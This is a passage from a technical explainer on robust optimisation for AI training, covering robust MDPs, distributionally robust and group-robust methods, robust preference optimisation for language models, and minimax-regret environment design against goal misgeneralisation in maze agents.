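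Suppose an engineer sees 3 failures in 300 runs of policy A. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.9%, and at that rate A's mean score would be 83. Policy B scores 90 every time, so it has the better worst case. With 30 failures in 3,000 runs, the interval extends only to about 1.4%, where A's mean would be 91, so A has the better worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) sets the range this way. It uses past observations to derive a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

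### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment by its rewards and its transition probabilities, the chances that an action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to each possible next situation $s'$. A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a range $\mathcal{P}$ of candidates:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

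Iyengar interprets this as a game. The designer chooses a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the probabilities that minimize its expected return.

Ordinary planning works backwards from the end of a run and gives each situation the value of its best action. The robust Bellman equation adds the adversary's choice at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

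Suppose a car can cross a junction or take a detour. Crossing is worth 100 if it succeeds and −500 if it fails, and the detour is worth 90. The failure rate for crossing lies between 0.5% and 2%. The planner assumes the worst rate, 2%, which makes crossing worth 88 on average, so the car takes the detour. The planner then uses 90 as the value of reaching the junction when evaluating the preceding situation.

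This backward calculation requires the range to be rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice for one situation and action doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. The worst case for a whole run then consists of the worst case at each step, and the planner can find these one at a time. Iyengar showed that this usually takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning. Without such structure, even approximating a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

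Rectangularity also makes the policy too cautious. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. One leg takes 14 minutes and the other 8, so the trip always takes 22. A rectangular range includes cases where the wind reverses midway and slows both legs, so the planner allows 28 minutes and grounds a drone whose battery lasts 25. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* cites a proof that iterated CVaR, which compounds caution at each step, is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular range. Iyengar himself warned that the assumption is not always appropriate, especially for problems with no fixed end.

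Weaker versions link some of the adversary's choices. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and the range is fully rectangular, the adversary can choose a different $p$ for each action and make both fail. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each situation but must use the same $p$ for both actions. A policy that picks between the actions by tossing a coin then reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. Grand-Clément also covers "lightning does not strike twice" ranges, which limit how many times the probabilities can depart from their estimates.

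### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same idea to any distribution of data, such as users, prompts or whole runs. Training data come from a distribution $P$, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$, called the radius:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[Z]$$

One common choice of $D$ is the KL divergence, which also appears in the RLHF objective. Another is the chi-squared divergence:

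$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{Q}{P}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

The table shows how large a radius the adversary needs to raise policy A's failure rate from 1% to various levels.

| Worst failure rate in the set | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | A's worst mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | 0.0019 | 0.0045 | 90 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 0.010 | 88 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.16 | 70 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 3.6 | −20 |

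B's score doesn't vary, so its worst-case mean is always 90. Training therefore selects B once the KL radius exceeds 0.0019, a number few designers could judge by intuition.

Sets like these can only reweight outcomes that already occur under $P$, whereas a Wasserstein set can also include new ones. It contains every distribution $Q$ that can be made from $P$ by moving probability no more than a fixed average distance, so an adversary can shift a familiar input to a nearby one that never appeared in training. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledge this advantage but point out that Wasserstein sets are harder to compute with.

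A Wasserstein set is more useful around a policy's inputs than around its scores. If scores can fall without limit, a set of radius 4 around the scores lowers every policy's worst-case mean by 4 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. A set around the inputs lowers a policy's mean more if small changes in its input cause large changes in its score, so it can change the ranking. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) accordingly turns a Wasserstein set into a penalty on the gradient of the training loss.

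### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR is itself a form of DRO. Let the adversary multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\xi\ \mathbb{E}_P[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}_P[\xi]=1$$

The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the worst outcomes until the total probability reaches 1. At $\alpha=0.05$ this happens after exactly the worst 5% of runs, and what remains is their average. For policy A, with a maximum weight of 20, this is

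$$0.2\times(-500)+0.8\times100=-20.$$

Other ambiguity sets also have a tail version. Duchi and Namkoong's results imply that a chi-squared set of radius $\rho$ has the worst-case mean

$$\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,0)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

This resembles the threshold formula for CVaR, but it squares each shortfall, so very bad runs count for more. Choosing a divergence therefore also means choosing how to weigh failures of different sizes.

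*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* extends the reweighting to runs with many steps. At each step $t$ the adversary multiplies the probability of the next situation by a factor $\delta_t$, and the factors along any run must satisfy

$$\delta_1(s_1\mid s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T\mid s_{T-1})\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The worst expected return under this budget equals the static CVaR of the whole run. In the earlier example of ten steps, each with a 10% chance of losing a point, $\alpha=0.1$ lets the adversary raise probabilities by a combined factor of at most ten over the run. Making a loss at the first step certain uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of 1.9 points. An adversary that tracks the running total of losses can distribute the budget better and raise the average loss to 2.85, which matches the static CVaR. If the adversary could use a factor of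 ten at every step, as a rectangular range would allow, the run would lose all ten points.

The planning algorithm built on this equivalence can still fail. In an example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the algorithm chooses an action with an estimated CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of 0. The algorithm in effect lets the policy respond to the adversary's choice of weights, although a real policy must be fixed before the adversary chooses. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) attributes the failure to this kind of gap between the value the algorithm assigns to a policy and the policy's actual CVaR.

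### Moving weight to the worst group

CVaR lets the adversary concentrate on any runs, including a few mislabelled or impossible examples. Group DRO restricts the adversary to groups that the designer has named, such as countries, dialects or types of task. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of these groups, and training minimises the loss $L_g$ of the worst-off group.

The algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group and alternates two updates. It first multiplies each weight by an amount that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1:

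$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The method then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g w_gL_g$. If two groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.9, one update with $\eta=1$ moves the weights to 33% and 67%. If the losses stayed the same, the group with the higher loss would have 97% of the weight after five updates. In practice, its loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weights settle.

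In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) reported that the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The gains depended on strong regularisation, because without it a large network can fit every group's training data and still fail on new examples.

The designer's choice of groups limits the protection that group DRO provides. Suppose policy A scores −500 for every user with a rare accent and 100 for everyone else. If users with the accent form their own group, that group's mean is −500 and training concentrates on it. If the groups are regions and 1% of users in each region have the accent, every group averages 94, so group DRO has no low-scoring group to prioritize.

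### Robust training on human preferences

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to language models. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method.) They built on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

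$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. Ramesh and colleagues compute the average loss for each group and minimise the largest.

They tested the idea with Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in each country as preferred and a randomly chosen alternative as rejected. With a related loss designed to reduce overfitting, group-robust training improved both the loss and the accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries on which the model was least accurate before this stage.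 In simulations, the method also beat giving small groups more weight, because a group can be hard to learn even if it has plenty of data.

In this method, the prompt names the group, so a sufficiently flexible model could give each group its own ideal answers. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises the worst group's regularised reward then also maximises the average, which weakens the theoretical case for the method. The benefit has to come from limits on the model, the data or the training time. Ramesh and colleagues also found no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult.

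A group-robust model still assumes that each group's own prompts and preferences stay the same. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, protect against three changes at once:

- **Groups:** the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses, within a limit on how far the proportions may move.
- **Prompts:** it alters the numerical representation of each prompt slightly, in the direction that increases the loss.
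- **Labels:** it assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels could be the wrong way round. At $\rho=5\%$, the loss for a pair is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ is 95%, so training stops pushing the model towards certainty.

The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of emotional text that a clustering algorithm had divided into six groups. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the model ranked correctly. The method in the row for groups alone is equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization.

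| Protection | Average, original data | Worst group, original data | Average, new mix of groups | Worst group, new mix of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Groups | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| Prompts | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 80.43 |
| Labels | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 77.98 |
| All three | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |

Protecting groups alone barely helped the worst group, even when the mix of groups changed. On a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, this method's worst-group accuracy under the new mix was 83.39%, slightly below DPO's 83.44%. Protecting prompts helped the worst group much more, perhaps because it also reduced overfitting. The groups were clusters found by an algorithm, which may not differ in their preferences as countries do, so this is a weak test of group robustness for real populations.

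Other methods define one set around the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels. WDPO and KLDPO, two 2025 variants of DPO, use Wasserstein and KL sets respectively. Sahu and Wells use Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, and report better results than earlier methods on mixtures of preferences that the model had not seen.

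In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider such sets too broad, because an adversary can concentrate on prompts that hardly anyone would write. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and answers, while human judgements stay noisy however many they collect. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore guards only against wrong labels. If a share $q$ of judges prefer the first answer, the adversary may move that share up or down by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. At $\rho=0.1$, a share of 70% could fall to about 56%, but a share of 99% only to about 96%, so the method penalizes a model's confidence more where judges disagree.

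Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by flipping preferences in the training data. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Preferences flipped | DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.80% | 32.56% | 31.31% | 27.20% |
| 30% | 28.23% | 27.76% | 27.70% | 27.04% |
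| 60% | 21.77% | 22.02% | 23.21% | 24.06% |

The largest radius did worst on clean data and best when most labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO beat all three versions. In a second test, the model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that had a limited number of phone calls to allocate. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons with clean labels and 63.9% with 30% flipped, while DPO fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Wrong labels should not make a method better, so chance may account for part of DPO-PRO's improvement.

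The argument that prompts need no protection also holds better during training than during use, because users then decide what to ask. Jian and Yang's results suggest that prompts do need protection, since protecting them helped more than protecting labels in most of their tests on the Qwen model.

### Choosing the size of the set

Critics of robust optimisation object that the results depend on a range that nobody knows how to choose. A range that is too small may exclude the real environment, and one that is too large makes the policy prepare for conditions that will never occur. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius, which together define the range, an important open question.

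Larger sets can also slow learning, because the worst-case mean depends on rare examples with large losses. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences in which a reweighting by a large factor $t$ costs about $t^k$. A smaller $k$ lets the adversary make more extreme changes. With $n$ training examples, the error in the worst-case objective shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

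Chi-squared sets have $k=2$, and halving the error takes four times as much data, as in ordinary training. At $k=1.25$, it takes 32 times as much. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can do substantially better on the hardest problems, although learning on well-behaved problems eventually reaches the ordinary rate. Sahu and Wells prove that robust preference training can also match the ordinary rate if, among other assumptions, the policy has a simple form and the training data cover the relevant differences between answers.

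*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that standard sets are especially unsuitable for the extreme tail. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The worst 5% of losses average 4.0, and a Wasserstein set of radius 0.1 raises this to 6.0. The worst millionth average 14.8, but the same set raises this to about 100,000, because moving a millionth of the probability by 100,000 units requires a radius of only 0.1. Chi-squared sets also inflate extreme risks, though less severely when the tail is light.

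To fix this, Deo estimates the shape of the tail at a level where there are still enough data, extrapolates from there, and excludes distributions with heavier tails. The worst-case risk then grows at about the same rate as the true risk. In tests on Danish fire losses and stock-market data, the resulting estimates were much less inflated than those from the standard sets and did not understate the risk. The method assumes that rarer losses follow the same pattern as the ones in the data, which may not hold if they have a different cause.

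For less extreme tails, designers can use data to calibrate the set. A confidence region shrinks as observations accumulate, so the policy becomes less cautious. But the region covers only estimation error. A set meant to cover changes in conditions must keep a radius above zero however much data there is. To choose that radius, Duchi and Namkoong suggest using past variation as a guide to future variation. Designers would divide their data into deliberately different parts, for example by outcome or difficulty, and choose the radius that works well across them.

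A soft set replaces the boundary with a charge $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the training distribution. With KL, the worst case has a simple formula:

$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-Z/\lambda}\big]$$

This is the exponential utility that CVaR replaced, with $\kappa=1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=1000$, the adversary raises policy A's failure rate to about 1.8%, and A scores 92, still ahead of B. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, which depends on the units of the reward, instead of setting a boundary.

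Ramesh and colleagues propose a less extreme version of group DRO that mixes the average loss with the worst group's loss. With five groups and an equal mixture, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. The right mixture depends on the application, and they leave choosing it to future work.

Calibration doesn't help if the range includes a plausible environment in which every policy does badly. If thick fog gives both A and B a mean of −1,000, their worst cases are equal, so the objective scores them the same however much they differ in clear weather. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because regret compares each policy with the best one available in the same environment.

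## The case for minimising the largest regret

Training for the worst environment goes wrong when no policy can succeed in some environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in random mazes, using an algorithm that kept selecting the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In most of these experiments, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the selected mazes, compared with about 18% of random ones. The mouse could learn nothing from the blocked mazes, and it did badly even in ordinary ones.

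Minimax regret replaces the lowest score with the largest regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_e\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,e)$$

A maze with unreachable cheese has zero regret because no policy could have done better, so it no longer counts as a bad case.

| Policy | Score in X | Score in Y | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
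| Q | 5 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

Worst-case value picks P, which gains 5 points in X and gives up 65 in Y. Minimax regret picks Q.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that it selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable environment, provided such a policy exists and scores clearly separate success from failure. Suppose successes score between 90 and 100, failures score between 0 and 10, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is never more than 10. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 80 there, so minimax regret rejects it. Maximising the average doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can make up for failing in a few environments by scoring slightly higher in the rest.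 Maximising the worst-case value doesn't either, because a single unsolvable environment gives every policy a worst score of 10 or less.

Herman Chernoff criticised the rule in 1954 because its ranking of two policies can depend on a third. If someone found a policy that scored 100 in X and 0 in Y, the best achievable score in X would rise to 100. P's largest regret would then be 90 and Q's 95, so P would rank higher, although neither policy had changed. A defender can answer that the discovery is relevant because it shows that 5 and 10 are both poor scores in X.

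Regret also compares expected returns, so minimising it does not guard against bad luck within an environment. Policy A from the earlier example has zero regret despite its rare, severe failures.

### Unsupervised environment design

To train for minimax regret, an algorithm has to find the environments where regret is high. Dennis and colleagues call this unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the algorithm chooses the settings. Each choice of settings is a "level". Their method, PAIRED, trains the policy alongside a second agent, the antagonist, and an adversary that designs levels. Each round has four steps:

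1. The adversary designs a level.
2. The policy and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the policy's average return.
4. Training adjusts the policy to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it.

The policy and the antagonist score the same on an unsolvable level, so the adversary gets no reward. It gets the most reward from levels that the antagonist can solve and the policy can't. As the policy learns to solve these levels, the adversary has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues found that PAIRED's policies did better in unfamiliar environments than policies trained on random or worst-case levels.

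However, the adversary learns slowly and can exploit accidental differences between the two agents. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that the adversary in a car-racing simulator often designed simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. They instead generated levels at random, estimated the policy's regret on each, and stored those with the highest estimates for repeated training. They used the new random levels only to estimate regret, whereas an earlier method, *Prioritized Level Replay*, also trained the policy on them.

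Training on less data sounds wasteful, but it has a theoretical justification. Suppose a fraction $p$ of training uses stored levels and the rest uses random ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the choice of levels can improve against the other, the policy's largest regret is within

$$2(1-p)(B^+-B^-)$$

of the lowest possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1, this is 0.2 at $p=0.9$. At $p=0.5$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on stored levels removes the gap, and in experiments it also improved results on unfamiliar mazes and Formula 1 tracks.

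The replay rule in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) favours levels with high estimated regret, but it also gives some weight to levels with old estimates, because estimates go out of date as the policy learns. Replay alone can use only the levels that the random generator produces. ACCEL, a 2022 method, makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the changed versions with high estimated regret.

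All these methods rely on estimates because true regret requires the best possible policy for every level. PAIRED uses its antagonist as a stand-in. Replay methods usually use one of two cheaper scores, which Jiang and colleagues describe. The first, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which a run went better than the policy's own predictions and counts disappointments as zero. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return so far on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the predicted return $\hat V(s_t)$ at each step of the run:

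$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\big)$$

### Goals that differ only in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret to goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. During training, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores nearly as well as one that goes to the cheese. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the first mouse will still navigate the maze well, but it will usually find no cheese in the corner.

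The definitions compare a true goal (reaching the cheese) with a proxy goal (reaching the corner). A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in a maze with cheese in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret above $C$ under the true goal. A maze with reachable cheese outside the corner is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

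The two theorems concern training that stops slightly short of its optimum, as real training does. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a fraction $f$ of training and a larger fraction $g$ of use.

**Average return.** If $f\le\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than $gC$ short of the best true return. One such policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $f$. In use, it loses more than $C$ on a fraction $g$ of levels. With $f=\varepsilon=0.01$, $C=0.5$ and $g=1$, a policy could come within 1% of the maximum in training and then lose over half of it in use.

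If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable (the minimax regret), its true return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally on every level and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and so on any mix of them. If the adversary finds regret only to within $\delta$ of the maximum, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$.

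The first theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. The comparison is also tilted towards minimax regret, because coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on every level is much harder than doing so on average. A policy within $f\varepsilon$ of the best average would also lose no more than $\varepsilon$, on average, on the distinguishing levels. In the example, training on the average would have to come within 0.01% of the maximum instead of 1%. The practical question is whether searching for high-regret levels achieves the same bound with less training.

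### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments built on 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels. The table's last column gives the share needed for training on random levels to produce the intended behaviour.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
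|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret, which the team calculated by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, performed best. It generalised well in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

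Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the algorithm also has to estimate regret. But at the lowest shares in Cheese on a Dish, even 1,500 million steps of training on random levels did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The team had made the dish easy to notice by including its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position once. When each position appeared once, even training on random levels produced fairly robust policies at low shares. How much protection a policy needs therefore depends partly on how easy the proxy is to learn.

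Regret-based training failed in several cases:

- **Rare levels:** every method except ACCEL with exact regret had a share below which it misgeneralised in at least one environment, because its random generator supplied too few distinguishing levels. With a share of zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese.
- **Poor estimates:** in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it estimated the best achievable return from the highest return so far. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse rarely scored well on the latter by chance, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL favoured other levels.
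- **Blind spots:** the team moved the cheese around a single maze, and some policies with good average results still missed it in certain positions.

The theorems and experiments also assume correct rewards in distinguishing levels, which designers may not be able to provide in rare situations.

### Better estimates of regret

The failure in Keys and Chests reflects a general weakness of the standard regret estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that both favour levels the policy already solves often. Positive value loss is high when runs go better than expected, but runs on hard levels tend to go worse than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo is high only if at least one run has gone well, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. If a policy has never solved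 a solvable level, its highest return so far is zero and the estimate is close to zero, however large the true regret.

Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for promising positions that the policy failed to use. Suppose a policy usually scores 0.2 from the start of a level, but one run reaches a position from which it usually scores 0.9. If the environment has no randomness, a better policy could reach that position every time, so the regret is at least 0.7. The method averages such estimates over the run. Because the predicted scores can be too high, it also sets the estimate to zero for any level that the policy has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that the policy has not yet solved.

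Mead and colleagues tested the new regret estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Replay did extremely poorly with either standard estimate but outperformed the other existing methods with the new one. The team also trained a level generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, so a high regret score can be traced to particular parts of the maze. The generator's advantage increased as the training mazes grew from 13-by-13 to 21-by-21, but training with it took about four times as long as with replay.

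*TRACED* (2025) adds a second term to positive value loss that measures how badly a model predicts the next situation. An agent probably has more to learn in a level where it cannot predict the results of its actions. None of these estimates guarantees that the algorithm will find the level with the largest true regret, so the second theorem doesn't directly cover policies trained with them.

### Whether high-regret levels are worth training on

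A policy can learn nothing from a high-regret level if it never succeeds there, because it never receives a reward. Some researchers therefore select levels by learnability, $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the policy's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest at a 50% success rate and zero for levels that the policy always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret.

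*Frontier Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas to choose problems for training language models. The model attempts each problem $n$ times. The regret score is zero if every attempt fails, and one minus the success rate otherwise. The table compares this score with learnability for eight attempts.

| Correct answers | Regret score | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
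| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The regret score prioritises the hardest problems that the model has solved, while learnability prioritises problems it solves about half the time. Both can miss a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, because eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Both also give low priority to a problem that the model fails 1% of the time, even if that failure would be severe.

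*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) replies that minimax regret is meant to limit the worst shortfall in any environment, whereas other methods maximise average performance or learning speed. The paper applies the same idea to games by searching over pairings of environments with other players, since a policy may do well against one opponent and badly against another in the same environment.

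The evidence partly fits this distinction. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared the two scores using the same algorithm. In a maze environment where they could calculate exact regret, training on regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels. In a more varied grid world, where they had to estimate regret, learnability did much better. But learnability did poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys, perhaps because it depends only on whether a run succeeded, not on what happened along the way.

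Monette and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. The guarantees for PAIRED and replay hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, and with neural networks on both sides there is little reason to expect this. Their method, NCC, starts with a fixed set of levels and lets the adversary adjust only the probability $y_i$ of each level $e_i$:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_y\ \sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,e_i)-\tau\sum_i y_i\log y_i$$

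The second term, weighted by $\tau$, rewards the adversary for spreading its choices over many levels. For a given policy, the adversary has a single best set of probabilities, proportional to $e^{\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,e_i)/\tau}$. If the adversary learns much faster than the policy, NCC provably reaches a policy that small adjustments can't improve.

This guarantee is still weaker than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem requires, because a policy that small adjustments can't improve may have a largest regret far above the minimum possible. The guarantee also applies only to the levels in the fixed set, and the practical version of NCC doesn't meet the proof's assumptions because it replaces levels during training.

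### When one policy cannot suit every environment

The second theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, but often it can't. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind either the left door or the right door, and the policy has one attempt and no clue. Tossing a coin gives a regret of 0.5 in both cases, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. Minimax regret then provides no reason to reduce regret below 0.5 in any other environment, even one where zero is achievable. Researchers call this regret stagnation.

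Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases, but the guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest achievable largest regret and the regret that is unavoidable in use. In the example, a policy could lose up to 0.5 in an environment where it need not lose anything. They point to a 2024 refinement of the rule that first minimises the largest regret, then reduces regret in the remaining environments.

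Another solution is to prepare more than one policy. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a rescue team that doesn't know which roads a disaster will block. The team can survey the area before it sets out, but it can rehearse only a few plans in advance. With $k$ policies, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_e\ \min_i\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_i,e).$$

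Minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even for one policy. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each clause becomes an environment, and the policy's action at each step sets one variable. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when its actions satisfy every clause.

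The exact algorithm, KAPS, is still practical for small problems. When given five minutes to find a single policy, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. In the larger of two disaster-rescue problems, the best single policy it found had a largest regret of 1.06, compared with 3.33 for a policy optimised for the average of the possible environments.

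On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition. In a task that involves crossing a frozen lake with holes in unknown places, the best single policy had a largest regret of 1.00, and two policies reduced it to zero. Two policies also eliminated regret in a power-management task. These results apply to policies that choose a fixed action in each situation, and the operator has to identify the environment before the run starts. Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because such a policy could identify its environment during the run and switch behaviour, which would make it equivalent to several policies.

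## The case for searching out failures and training on them

Minimax regret training focuses on environments where a policy could have done much better. Adversarial training searches for failures directly, adds them to the training data, and repeats the search on the improved policy. For instance, once the search finds the input that makes policy A fail, the trainer can include it in every batch.

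### When one failure is too many

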